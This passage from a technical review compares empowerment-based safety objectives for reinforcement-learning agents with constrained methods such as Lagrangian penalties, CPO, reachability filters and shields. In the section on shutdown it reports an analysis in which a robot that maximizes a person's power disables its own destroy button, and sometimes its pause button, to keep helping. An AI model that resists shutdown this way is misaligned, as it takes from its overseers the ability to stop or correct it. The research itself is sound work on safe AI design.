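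Salge and Polani also warn about short horizons. A robot that protects a person's options over the next few seconds might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would not account for a restriction whose benefits come later. They compare such restrictions with environmental laws, which limit what people may do now to prevent long-term damage.

### Freeing a person from a trap

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a helper could free a simulated person without knowing where the person wanted to go. The person stood in a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for them to move, and the helper could move the blocks one cell at a time. One helper guessed the person's goal from their movements. Another maximized the person's empowerment, which it estimated by counting the different outcomes of 1,000 random action sequences. The table shows how often the person reached the goal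 in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Helper | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Guesses among all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

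The helpers that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and neither of them moved again. The helper could have moved the block at any time, so nothing irreversible had happened, but the person was stuck. A helper that maximizes the person's empowerment would move the block, because the block occupies a cell the person could otherwise use. This is good evidence that protecting options can prevent a trap that the helper itself creates, although the person took longer to reach the goal.

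In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the grid harder by using up to ten blocks. Their helper maximized the person's effective empowerment, the influence the person actually uses. It clearly beat the method of Du and colleagues in the grids with more blocks, where the older method did worse than a helper acting at random. The researchers also tested both methods in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a partner program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the average score was 91 with the new helper, 69 with a random one and 5 with the older method. The new helper also beat the random one in two other kitchens, 72 to 59 and 8.4 to 6.0. These scores measure how well the pair did the job, so they don't show whether the helper prevented any permanent loss.

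The same paper proves that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well a person does on average, if the horizon is long enough. Like the proof by Ji, Levine and colleagues, this proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over all possibilities, which is a poor fit for safety. It also assumes that the person can eventually reach any state, which is no longer true once the person falls into a trap.

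In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested a related measure that counts the goals a person could achieve. A locked door confined a simulated person to part of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. The robot could undo the existing confinement, but it faced no choice between helping the person and causing irreversible harm.

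### When a person wants to commit

Many of the things people want to do close off other options. Suppose a person is choosing among eight binding contracts, and signing any one of them fixes everything the helper measures, so the person's empowerment falls from 3 bits to zero. If the helper receives c points per bit at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, it loses 300c points when the person signs. Unless some other reward outweighs that loss, the helper scores higher by preventing the signature. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a couple who want a child. Parents have fewer choices of holiday, but people wouldn't want an assistant to try to keep them childless for that reason.

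The grid experiments could not reveal this problem, because a person who reached the goal gave up nothing by doing so. Du and colleagues' second experiment could, because it used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program that could override the player's controls received a reward for successful landings but could not see the flags. One version also received a bonus based on a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of the lander's final positions across ten random simulated flights.

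The researchers first tried the copilots with deliberately flawed simulated pilots. The table shows the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Chooses a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

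Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds without the bonus and 33% with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, but it also took away some of the player's control over the side thrusters. A round counted as a failure if the craft crashed, ran out of time or flew off the screen, so the success rates don't show how many crashes the bonus prevented.

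The improvement depended on giving the bonus a small weight. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001, which they then used with people. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This is an example of the commitment problem. A lander can reach far fewer places from the ground than from the air, so a large enough bonus outweighed the reward for landing, as it did for the agents that loitered near their goals. Hovering is also unsafe in the long run, because a real spacecraft would run out of fuel.

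Another approach is to let the helper do only what the person was about to do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trained a coding assistant to complete predictable text and stop where a language model became unsure what the programmer would write next. The reasoning is that predictable actions carry little information, so programmers lose little influence by handing them over and still make the real decisions. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. The programmers also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it, 9.6 characters per suggestion compared with 12.9.

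Programmers could delete anything this assistant wrote, so the study did not test irreversible actions. Predictability would be a poor guide to when an assistant should take such actions. Someone who tells a computer to erase a folder nearly always answers "yes" when it asks for confirmation, so an assistant trained this way would learn to fill in the "yes", even though the confirmation exists for the rare occasion when the person would have said no. This would be a serious flaw in assistants that carry out predictable actions automatically, which Ellis and colleagues suggest as an extension of the method.

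### Asking before an irreversible act

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to solve the commitment problem by changing what the helper measures. They define a person's power in bits as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals g the person might have

where C(g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g, reduced for delay, and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2, that favours reliable options. A person who can certainly achieve any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. C(g) takes the robot's own behaviour into account. If the robot would never let the person sign, the person cannot achieve any of the eight contracts, and those 3 bits disappear.

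By this measure, a robot should sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible act but eventually obey. In the paper's example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot acts only after hearing the same order a set number of times in a row, and otherwise starts again. Each order takes one step, and each step multiplies the value of success by 0.99. The paper's formula gives the values in the second column, and the third follows from the same assumptions.

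| Times the person must give the order | Value of C for the outcome the person wants | Chance that the robot does the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.14% |

The best choice is two orders, which means one request for confirmation. A second request would prevent most of the remaining errors, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit.

This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on two favourable assumptions. First, the model treats each repetition as an independent chance to catch the mistake, but a person who has misread a contract would confirm the same mistake each time. Second, the robot commits in advance to obeying after the chosen number of orders, and considers only the person's power when the person starts to decide. Heitzig and Potham found in their earlier analysis that a robot asks more often when it gives more weight to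 the future, because every delay prolongs the person's choice. Neither paper tests the confirmation rule in an experiment.

### The helper's shutdown and the person's death

A robot whose objective depends only on a person's options may still resist shutdown if the person relies on its help. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings of their model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It also disables the pause button if it estimates that its help is valuable enough or expects the person to press a button too often. Heitzig and Potham suggest making people less dependent on the robot by having it plan for the possibility that it will one day start acting at random or against people's interests, but they have not tested this.

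The designer also has to decide how to model the person's death, and the equations make it easy to get this wrong. The robot tries to minimize a discounted total of penalties. In the simplest version for one person, the penalty at each step is 1/2^I, which is 1 when the person has no power and 1/2 when they have 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long life with 1 bit of power adds up to a penalty of about 50. If the person dies and the model keeps counting steps with no power, the total is about 100, so the robot protects the person. But if the model stops at death, the total is at most 1, and the robot would prefer an early death to a long life with less than about 6.6 bits of power.

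### Options that belong to different people

Salge and Polani note that when one person fully controls a shared part of the world, nobody else has any control over it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how an assistant that helps only its user affects a bystander. The researchers simulated all three in 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. One kind of assistant maximized the user's effective empowerment, and the other worked towards the user's inferred goal. The researchers compared the bystander's three-step effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

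| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. Letting the assistant pull boxes back did not reduce the losses, because its objective gave it no reason to restore the bystander's options.

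Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, as disempowerment. If they applied that definition literally, an assistant that affected the bystander no differently from a random one could, by chance, count as disempowering in up to half of the layouts. The 96% figure is far higher and comes from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their estimates already assumed the bystander would move at random.

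The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where a person needed a key to reach a goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of bystanders grows, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

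A plain sum still allows the assistant to take away one person's last choice if someone else gains more than one bit. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power with a formula that gives extra weight to those who have little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people

The parameter ξ sets the strength of the protection. With ξ at 1, if two people have one bit each, no gain for one can justify taking the other's last bit. But when three people have one bit each, the robot will take one person's last bit if that gives each of the other two more than two bits. Protecting one person's last bit against any gains to a million others who also start with one bit each requires a ξ of about 20.

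At that setting, the robot's choices depend almost entirely on how they affect the person with the least power. It would permanently cut one person's options from 1,024 to 4 if that gave someone with two options an extra thousandth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way to guarantee everyone a minimum of individual rights. They have not yet tested the formula with more than one person.

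## Comparison with explicit safety constraints

An agent that protects its own or a person's options has to infer danger from a loss of options, while an explicit safety constraint lets the designer specify what is dangerous. The two approaches can lead to completely different judgments about which places are safe. The best argument for using them together is that they require different information.

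### Limits on expected cost

The usual mathematical form of a constraint is a constrained Markov decision process, an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a cost added. At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 if it is touching an obstacle and 0 if it isn't. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost, the problem is to

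maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit the designer chooses. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes this as the standard framework for safe exploration. One reason is that a safety requirement usually has a point at which the system satisfies it, and lowering the cost further brings no useful gain. The limit d marks that point.

Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. They try to solve

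min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The expression after "max over π of" is the Lagrangian, and the weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays below.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can go through a crowded hall, which earns a reward of 10 but causes an average of 1 collision per trip, or through a quiet corridor, which earns a reward of 6 and causes an average of 0.1 collisions. The limit is 0.4 collisions per trip. The table shows each route's reward minus λ times its collisions.

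| λ | Hall | Corridor | Robot's choice | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | Hall | 1.0 |
| 4.44 | 5.56 | 5.56 | Either | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Corridor | 0.1 |

The best policy within the limit takes the hall on one trip in three, which gives exactly 0.4 collisions and an average reward of 7.33. A λ that varies around 4.44 can approach this result, but the robot may keep switching between colliding too often and making too few deliveries through the hall.

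The limit applies only to the average. An average cost of 25 per episode can mean 25 in every episode, or zero in 24 episodes and 625 in the 25th. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that this still permits rare catastrophes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may also break the limit during training, while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need other safeguards.

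Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam developed with others, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It changes the policy only slightly at each update and shrinks any update whose predicted cost is too high. In tests with simulated robots, CPO stayed near the limit, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. The proof behind it promises less. It allows the cost after an update to exceed d by as much as

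√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted size of the update and ε is the most that the new choice of action in any one state changes the expected later cost. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the possible excess is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never be more than 100, so in this case the proof guarantees nothing.

### Filters, shields and reset checks

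Safety filters, which check individual actions, can offer stronger guarantees. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) begins with a failure set, which contains every state that must never occur. A robot can be outside this set but unable to avoid entering it. Suppose a robot on a narrow walkway is moving towards a stairwell at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, so if it is 1.5 metres from the edge, it can no longer avoid falling. A safe set contains only states from which the robot can avoid failure forever.

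Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set. Let g(x) be a margin that is negative when state x is a failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The program works backwards through time with

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here u is the robot's action, d (no longer the cost limit) is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and f gives the next state. V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts in state x, it acts as well as possible, and the disturbances are as bad as possible. If V(x) is at least zero, the robot can stay safe when it starts in x. The filter allows an action if V is also at least zero in the next state under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

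This is the most permissive filter that still guarantees safety, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion grid points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the approximation doesn't guarantee safety.

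A control barrier function is a cheaper substitute that usually protects a smaller safe set. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

in the simple case where α is a constant. If a robot can set its speed directly, h can be its distance from the stairwell. With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at half a metre per second from half a metre away. For a robot that needs time to brake, distance alone doesn't work, and Hsu and colleagues note that finding a valid function is often difficult.

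A third kind of filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback, such as full braking, and allows the action only if the simulation ends in a known safe state. The fallback from the previous step remains available, so the robot always has a safe choice as long as the simulator is accurate. C-STEP, Daubt and Redder's collision-avoidance method, also simulates possible paths, but it measures how much space they cover. The filter needs only one path that ends safely, even if that path leaves the robot little room to move.

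Shields serve a similar purpose to filters, but Oh and colleagues distinguish the two because a shield relies on a simplified model with finitely many states. A probabilistic shield compares actions by their chance of leading to an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such a shield can clearly outperform leading constrained methods.

The methods most similar to empowerment learn which states an agent can't come back from. Leave No Trace, an earlier algorithm, checks whether the agent has returned to its usual starting states and calls a person if it hasn't. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues instead train a network on human labels to recognize irreversible states. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first one by binary search, which takes about 10 checks for a record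 of 1,000 steps. After reaching that state, the agent receives less than the lowest possible task reward at every step.

In difficult object-handling tasks, this agent needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It still had to enter some irreversible states to learn about them, so the method reduces accidents but can't rule them out. The labels also don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Achiam objects to defining safety as reversibility because this forbids beneficial irreversible acts as well as harmful ones. Long-horizon empowerment has the same problem.

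| Method | What it guarantees | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | At best, an average cost within the limit after training | A cost for each kind of harm, and the limit |
| Reachability analysis | No failure wherever the robot can avoid one | Failure set, dynamics and bounds on disturbances |
| Control barrier function | The robot stays inside one chosen safe set | Dynamics and a valid barrier function |
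| Simulated fallback | A safe fallback is always available | Failure set, simulator, fallback and known safe end states |
| Probabilistic shield | A limited chance of reaching an unsafe state | Unsafe states and a finite model with transition probabilities |
| Learned reversibility check | Nothing | Labels and someone to reset the robot |

The guarantees in the middle four rows hold only if the model is right. Hsu and colleagues describe them as applying only under stated operating conditions, not as ensuring absolute safety.

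### Forbidden squares and narrow doorways

Suppose a robot can drive along a permitted lane, from which it can reach 8 end states, or cross a forbidden square, such as a playground or a field of seedlings, from which it can reach 1,024. Its empowerment is 3 bits in the lane and 10 bits in the square. A constraint that allows zero steps in the square keeps the robot out. An empowerment bonus with weight β gives it 7β more reward per step in the square than in the lane.

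Changing the weight β doesn't fix this, because any positive value favours the square. Setting a minimum level of empowerment doesn't help either, because it would have to be above 10 bits to exclude the square and at most 3 bits to allow the lane. Any rule that treats more empowerment as safer will rank the square above the lane.

In one of Achiam's tests, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay between two lines that are closer together than the circle is wide. The lines aren't physical walls, so crossing one violates the safety constraint but has no other effect. If the robot has as much room to move outside the lines as between them, empowerment gives it no reason to turn back.

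The opposite mistake is to treat a harmless place as dangerous. People want drones to dock, cars to park and robots to go through doors, but each reduces the options available over a short horizon. In the tunnel experiment in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated empowerment fell in the corners of the box as well as in the tunnels, although the ball could sit in a corner without harm. Suppose a car has 6 bits of empowerment on an open road and 2 bits in a garage. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying parked forever gives up bonuses worth about 400β points, whereas a constraint that forbids collisions adds no penalty for parking.

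A minor collision can leave empowerment unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* criticizes an earlier method for assuming that unsafe events end the episode, since a car that bumps into another can usually drive on. The car can still reach the same places as before, so it has lost no options, but a designer can penalize each bump directly.

### How empowerment prices a crash

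A crash that disables the agent reduces empowerment, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose the agent crashes with probability e whatever it does, and all crashes look alike. If it doesn't crash, it ends in whichever of N distinguishable states it has chosen.

Once we know the action, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the agent crashed. Call that uncertainty h(e). Before we know the action, we are also uncertain which state the agent chose, but this matters only if it survives. So

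H(S′ | A) = h(e)

H(S′) = h(e) + (1 − e) × H(S′ | no crash)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (1 − e) × H(S′ | no crash). This is largest when the N states are equally likely, which gives

empowerment = (1 − e) × log₂ N

An agent in a place with a 50% risk of crashing and 1,024 end states has 5 bits of empowerment. In a riskless place with 16 end states it has only 4, so an agent that goes where empowerment is highest chooses the risky place and accepts a 50% chance of being destroyed. The next table shows how many end states a risky place needs to give more empowerment than the riskless one.

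| Chance of a crash | End states needed to beat 16 without risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 25% | 41 |
| 50% | 257 |
| 90% | More than a trillion |

A single extra end state is enough to outweigh a 2% chance of crashing, because empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of end states. Going from 16 end states to 17 adds about 2% to the number of bits, slightly more than a 2% crash risk takes away.

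The risk of a crash may not lower empowerment over a short horizon. If any crash happens where the agent was heading, the position of the wreck reveals the agent's action just as a safe arrival would. The agent would have to calculate empowerment over a longer horizon to detect that a crash would leave it unable to move.

Adding up empowerment over time makes the agent more careful, as it did at the collapsing bridge. With one-step empowerment and a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the riskless place is worth 400 bits in total. The place with 1,024 end states is worth only about 10 bits if it carries a 50% risk at every step, so the agent stays away. But if the 50% risk comes only once, on the way in, the place is worth 500 bits and the agent enters. The agent also enters if the risk is 1% at every step, because the place is then worth about 497 bits, although the agent will survive for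 only 100 steps on average.

Under a constraint, the number of end states doesn't affect the permitted risk. If the designer allows one crash in 1,000 trips, all of these gambles are too dangerous, whether the agent can reach 17 end states from the risky place or a trillion.

### Why no fixed weight equals a limit

Even a penalty on collisions themselves is hard to convert into a limit on collisions. Achiam points out that a designer can't work out the right weight from the desired level of safety before training. In the delivery example, the robot changes route at a weight of 4.44. If the deliveries became twice as valuable, that weight would rise to 8.89, although the limit would still be 0.4 collisions. A weight of 5 would keep the robot out of the hall before the change and send it through the hall every time afterwards.

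In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) state conditions under which a fixed weight is enough. The penalty must depend on how far the cost exceeds the limit, and its weight must be at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier. In the delivery example, a fixed weight works if the penalty is zero below the limit. With any weight above 4.44, the robot gains by using the hall until it reaches 0.4 collisions per trip, and loses by using it more.

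The designer still has to state the limit and needs some idea of the multiplier. Hazra and colleagues also add a small incentive for staying below the limit, so with a weight well above 4.44, the robot would keep collisions slightly below 0.4 and give up some reward.

An empowerment weight is less directly tied to the limit, because the calculation may not include the number of violations at all. Suppose the robot has 3 bits of empowerment in the hall and 4 in the corridor, and receives β points per bit for each trip. It compares 10 + 3β for the hall with 6 + 4β for the corridor, and prefers the corridor once β is above 4. If the robot bumped into five people per trip through the hall instead of one, without losing any options, the threshold would still be 4. If the robot had more empowerment in the hall than in the corridor, increasing β would make it more likely to use the hall.

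A program could adjust β during training, as Lagrangian methods adjust λ, until violations fell below the limit. But counting violations requires a definition of harm, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. In the forbidden square example, no positive β would work, so the program would end up removing the bonus.

### Dangers that nobody listed

The standard objection to constraints is that they protect only against dangers someone has foreseen and described correctly. Achiam considers a similar criticism, that constrained learning just moves the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) from the reward to the cost. Achiam answers that programs can learn costs from people's judgements, as they already learn rewards. A cost may also be easier to reuse. A rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is building, while a reward for assembling one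 product is of little use for assembling another.

Empowerment doesn't need an explicit safety rule. Daubt and Redder's method, for example, needs only a model of a drone's dynamics and a way to recognize a path that ends badly, not a map of the obstacles.

This advantage is smaller than it seems, because a fallback filter can use the same information. A simulator that can detect a collision already contains a failure set. A designer who knows how to stop the robot can then block any action after which braking would end in a collision. Such a filter would allow the narrow doorway, since one safe path is enough, and would block the 50% gamble.

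The case for empowerment is stronger when getting trapped doesn't end the episode. The robot wedged between two shelves hasn't collided hard enough to end the episode, entered a forbidden area or incurred a cost. A filter that treats a stationary robot as safe, as some do, would let it stay there forever. Hsu and colleagues joke that some customers may return a robot that stays safe by never moving. Empowerment measured over a suitable horizon falls when the robot gets wedged, even if nobody anticipated the gap between the shelves.

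The methods of Xie and colleagues could also detect the gap, but only after the robot had been stuck and someone had labelled the result. Their advantage is that a person can label a state irreversible even when the robot still moves freely, such as after a robot arm pushes an object off a table. An empowerment estimate based only on the arm's position would not change.

A designer could sensibly use constraints for known dangers and empowerment to choose among the actions the constraints allow. A filter would keep the robot out of the forbidden square. Within the remaining area, an empowerment bonus would steer it away from gaps where it might get stuck. The bonus could still make the robot loiter or avoid parking, so the designer would need to keep its weight small. But if the weight were wrong, the robot would lose time and complete fewer tasks without violating the listed limits.

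### Intrinsic drives within a limit

The clearest experiment on such a combination uses a drive other than empowerment. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, trained agents without a task to spread their visits over as many states as possible, subject to a limit on total cost. The program estimates how evenly the visits are spread from the distance between each state and its nearest neighbours. It adjusts the safety weight using the actual, undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric vehicle, whose battery runs down by the full amount whether it uses the power now or later.

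The experiments used five simulated worlds, with ten training runs in each. In the simpler worlds, the agent had to avoid a hazard in the middle of an area or keep a cart within a permitted region. In the hardest, a car-like robot had to avoid fixed hazards, moving objects and a wrong button. An agent that maximized the same spread without a limit explored widely in every world but violated the limit. Two agents trained with an existing constrained method kept within the limit but explored poorly in three of the five worlds. Only the combined method ended up both exploring well and respecting the limit.

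Yang and Spaan then used the trained agents to guide the learning of specific tasks, such as driving to a goal or pressing the right button. Agents guided by the unconstrained explorer learned fast but were not clearly safer than agents that started from scratch. Agents with an overcautious guide were very safe but did the tasks worse than agents with no guide. Agents guided by the combined method's agent learned fast and stayed within the limit.

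This is good evidence that an intrinsic reward and a constraint can work together, but weaker evidence about empowerment. An agent rewarded for spreading its visits gains by going to new states, while an empowerment-seeking agent gains by being able to reach them. Near the end of an episode, an agent that spreads its visits may even benefit from entering a trap the constraint permits, because the trap is a new state and the agent has little time left to visit others.

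Other recent methods use intrinsic rewards to make the constraint itself work better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, argue that ordinary Lagrangian penalties act too late, because the weight begins to rise only after a violation. They add a penalty that grows as the agent's expected cost approaches the limit:

penalty = −(1/τ) × log(distance below the limit)

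With τ at 10, the penalty is zero at a distance of 1, 0.23 at 0.1 and 0.46 at 0.01. Below that, it rises linearly. An additional intrinsic reward encourages the agent to reduce cost near the limit. This reward is calculated from the designer's cost function, so it can't reveal a danger that the function leaves out.

Hazra and colleagues' incentive for staying below the limit also begins before a violation. In their illustration, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the incentive keeps growing as the robot gets safer, the robot stays well away from the water and never reaches the rock, much as agents with a large empowerment bonus loitered near their goals. Hazra and colleagues therefore use a function that levels off, so that extra caution soon stops increasing the incentive.

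### Results on shared benchmarks

Oh and colleagues showed that a hard constraint need not reduce performance in the long run. They considered a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the agent out of the largest safe set. The filter never alters a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy is still available. Every other policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, so none can perform better than the best safe one. An algorithm that finds the best policy with the filter in place therefore finds the best safe policy. The proof requires the agent to start in the safe set and the rules of the world to stay the same.

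The tests of this idea used Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robots and tasks with safety costs. In one task, a car had to reach a goal without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square boundary. In another, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the boundary. Each method had five training runs.

| Method | Violations during training | Final performance |
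|---|---|---|
| Filter that simulates braking | None | As good as or better than the others |
| Filter with a learned safety value | Some, but fewer than without a filter | As good as or better than SAC and CPO |
| SAC; a violation ends the episode | Most on the circle task | Similar to the filters on the goal task |
| CPO | Most on the goal task | Lower within the training budget |

The braking filter had an easy fallback, because a stationary car was safe in both tasks. A drone or a car on a motorway would need a more complicated one. Even so, zero violations during training is a stronger result than any in the empowerment literature. Daubt and Redder's most cautious drone failed on only one map in 100, but they tested it after training, when it had already learned from its crashes.

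CPO had the most violations on Oh and colleagues' goal task, although *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says it maintains safety throughout training. The result is less surprising given how little CPO's proof can guarantee.

Methods that adjust a penalty have mixed results. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that must rely on camera images, found that a fixed cost penalty did not ensure that agents stayed within the cost limit. A standard Lagrangian method kept costs close to the limit, but they fluctuated around it, and the method often earned the least reward. A PID-controlled version, which also reacts to how far costs currently exceed the limit and how that excess is changing, met the limits consistently and usually performed best.

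The same kind of PID method failed on FormulaOne, a driving task used in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026). Three other constrained algorithms, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O, stayed within a cost limit of 25 on the easiest level but exceeded it on both harder levels, where they also earned almost no reward. P3O reached a cost of 133. Each result comes from three runs of a million steps with default settings, so better tuning might have helped. The paper's own method, which adds warnings from a network that interprets images, did better. The paper attributes the other methods' failures to the lack of any signal before the harm occurs.

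Empowerment could in principle provide such a signal, because it falls while a fast-moving drone is still some distance from a wall. But combining a constraint with an intrinsic reward does not always work. A Lagrangian agent with RND, a bonus for unfamiliar states, was among the methods that failed on the harder levels. This result doesn't rule out empowerment, because novelty is a poor guide to danger.

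As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare an empowerment objective with constrained methods on Safety Gymnasium or any other shared benchmark. The pendulum experiment planned in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* would come closest because it also includes explicit penalties.

The outcome of a comparison would depend on how the simulator represents a violation. If crossing a boundary ends the path, as it did for Oh and colleagues' SAC agent, the boundary can affect an empowerment estimate as a wall would. If crossing it only adds a cost, as in Achiam's circle task, the boundary doesn't affect the estimate, and the constrained agent should win easily. A fair test would give both agents the same simulator and include both open areas that the constraints forbid and places where a robot can get stuck that the constraints don't list. It should also count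 costs over all of training, as Achiam recommends, since an agent that ends up safe may have crashed many times while learning.
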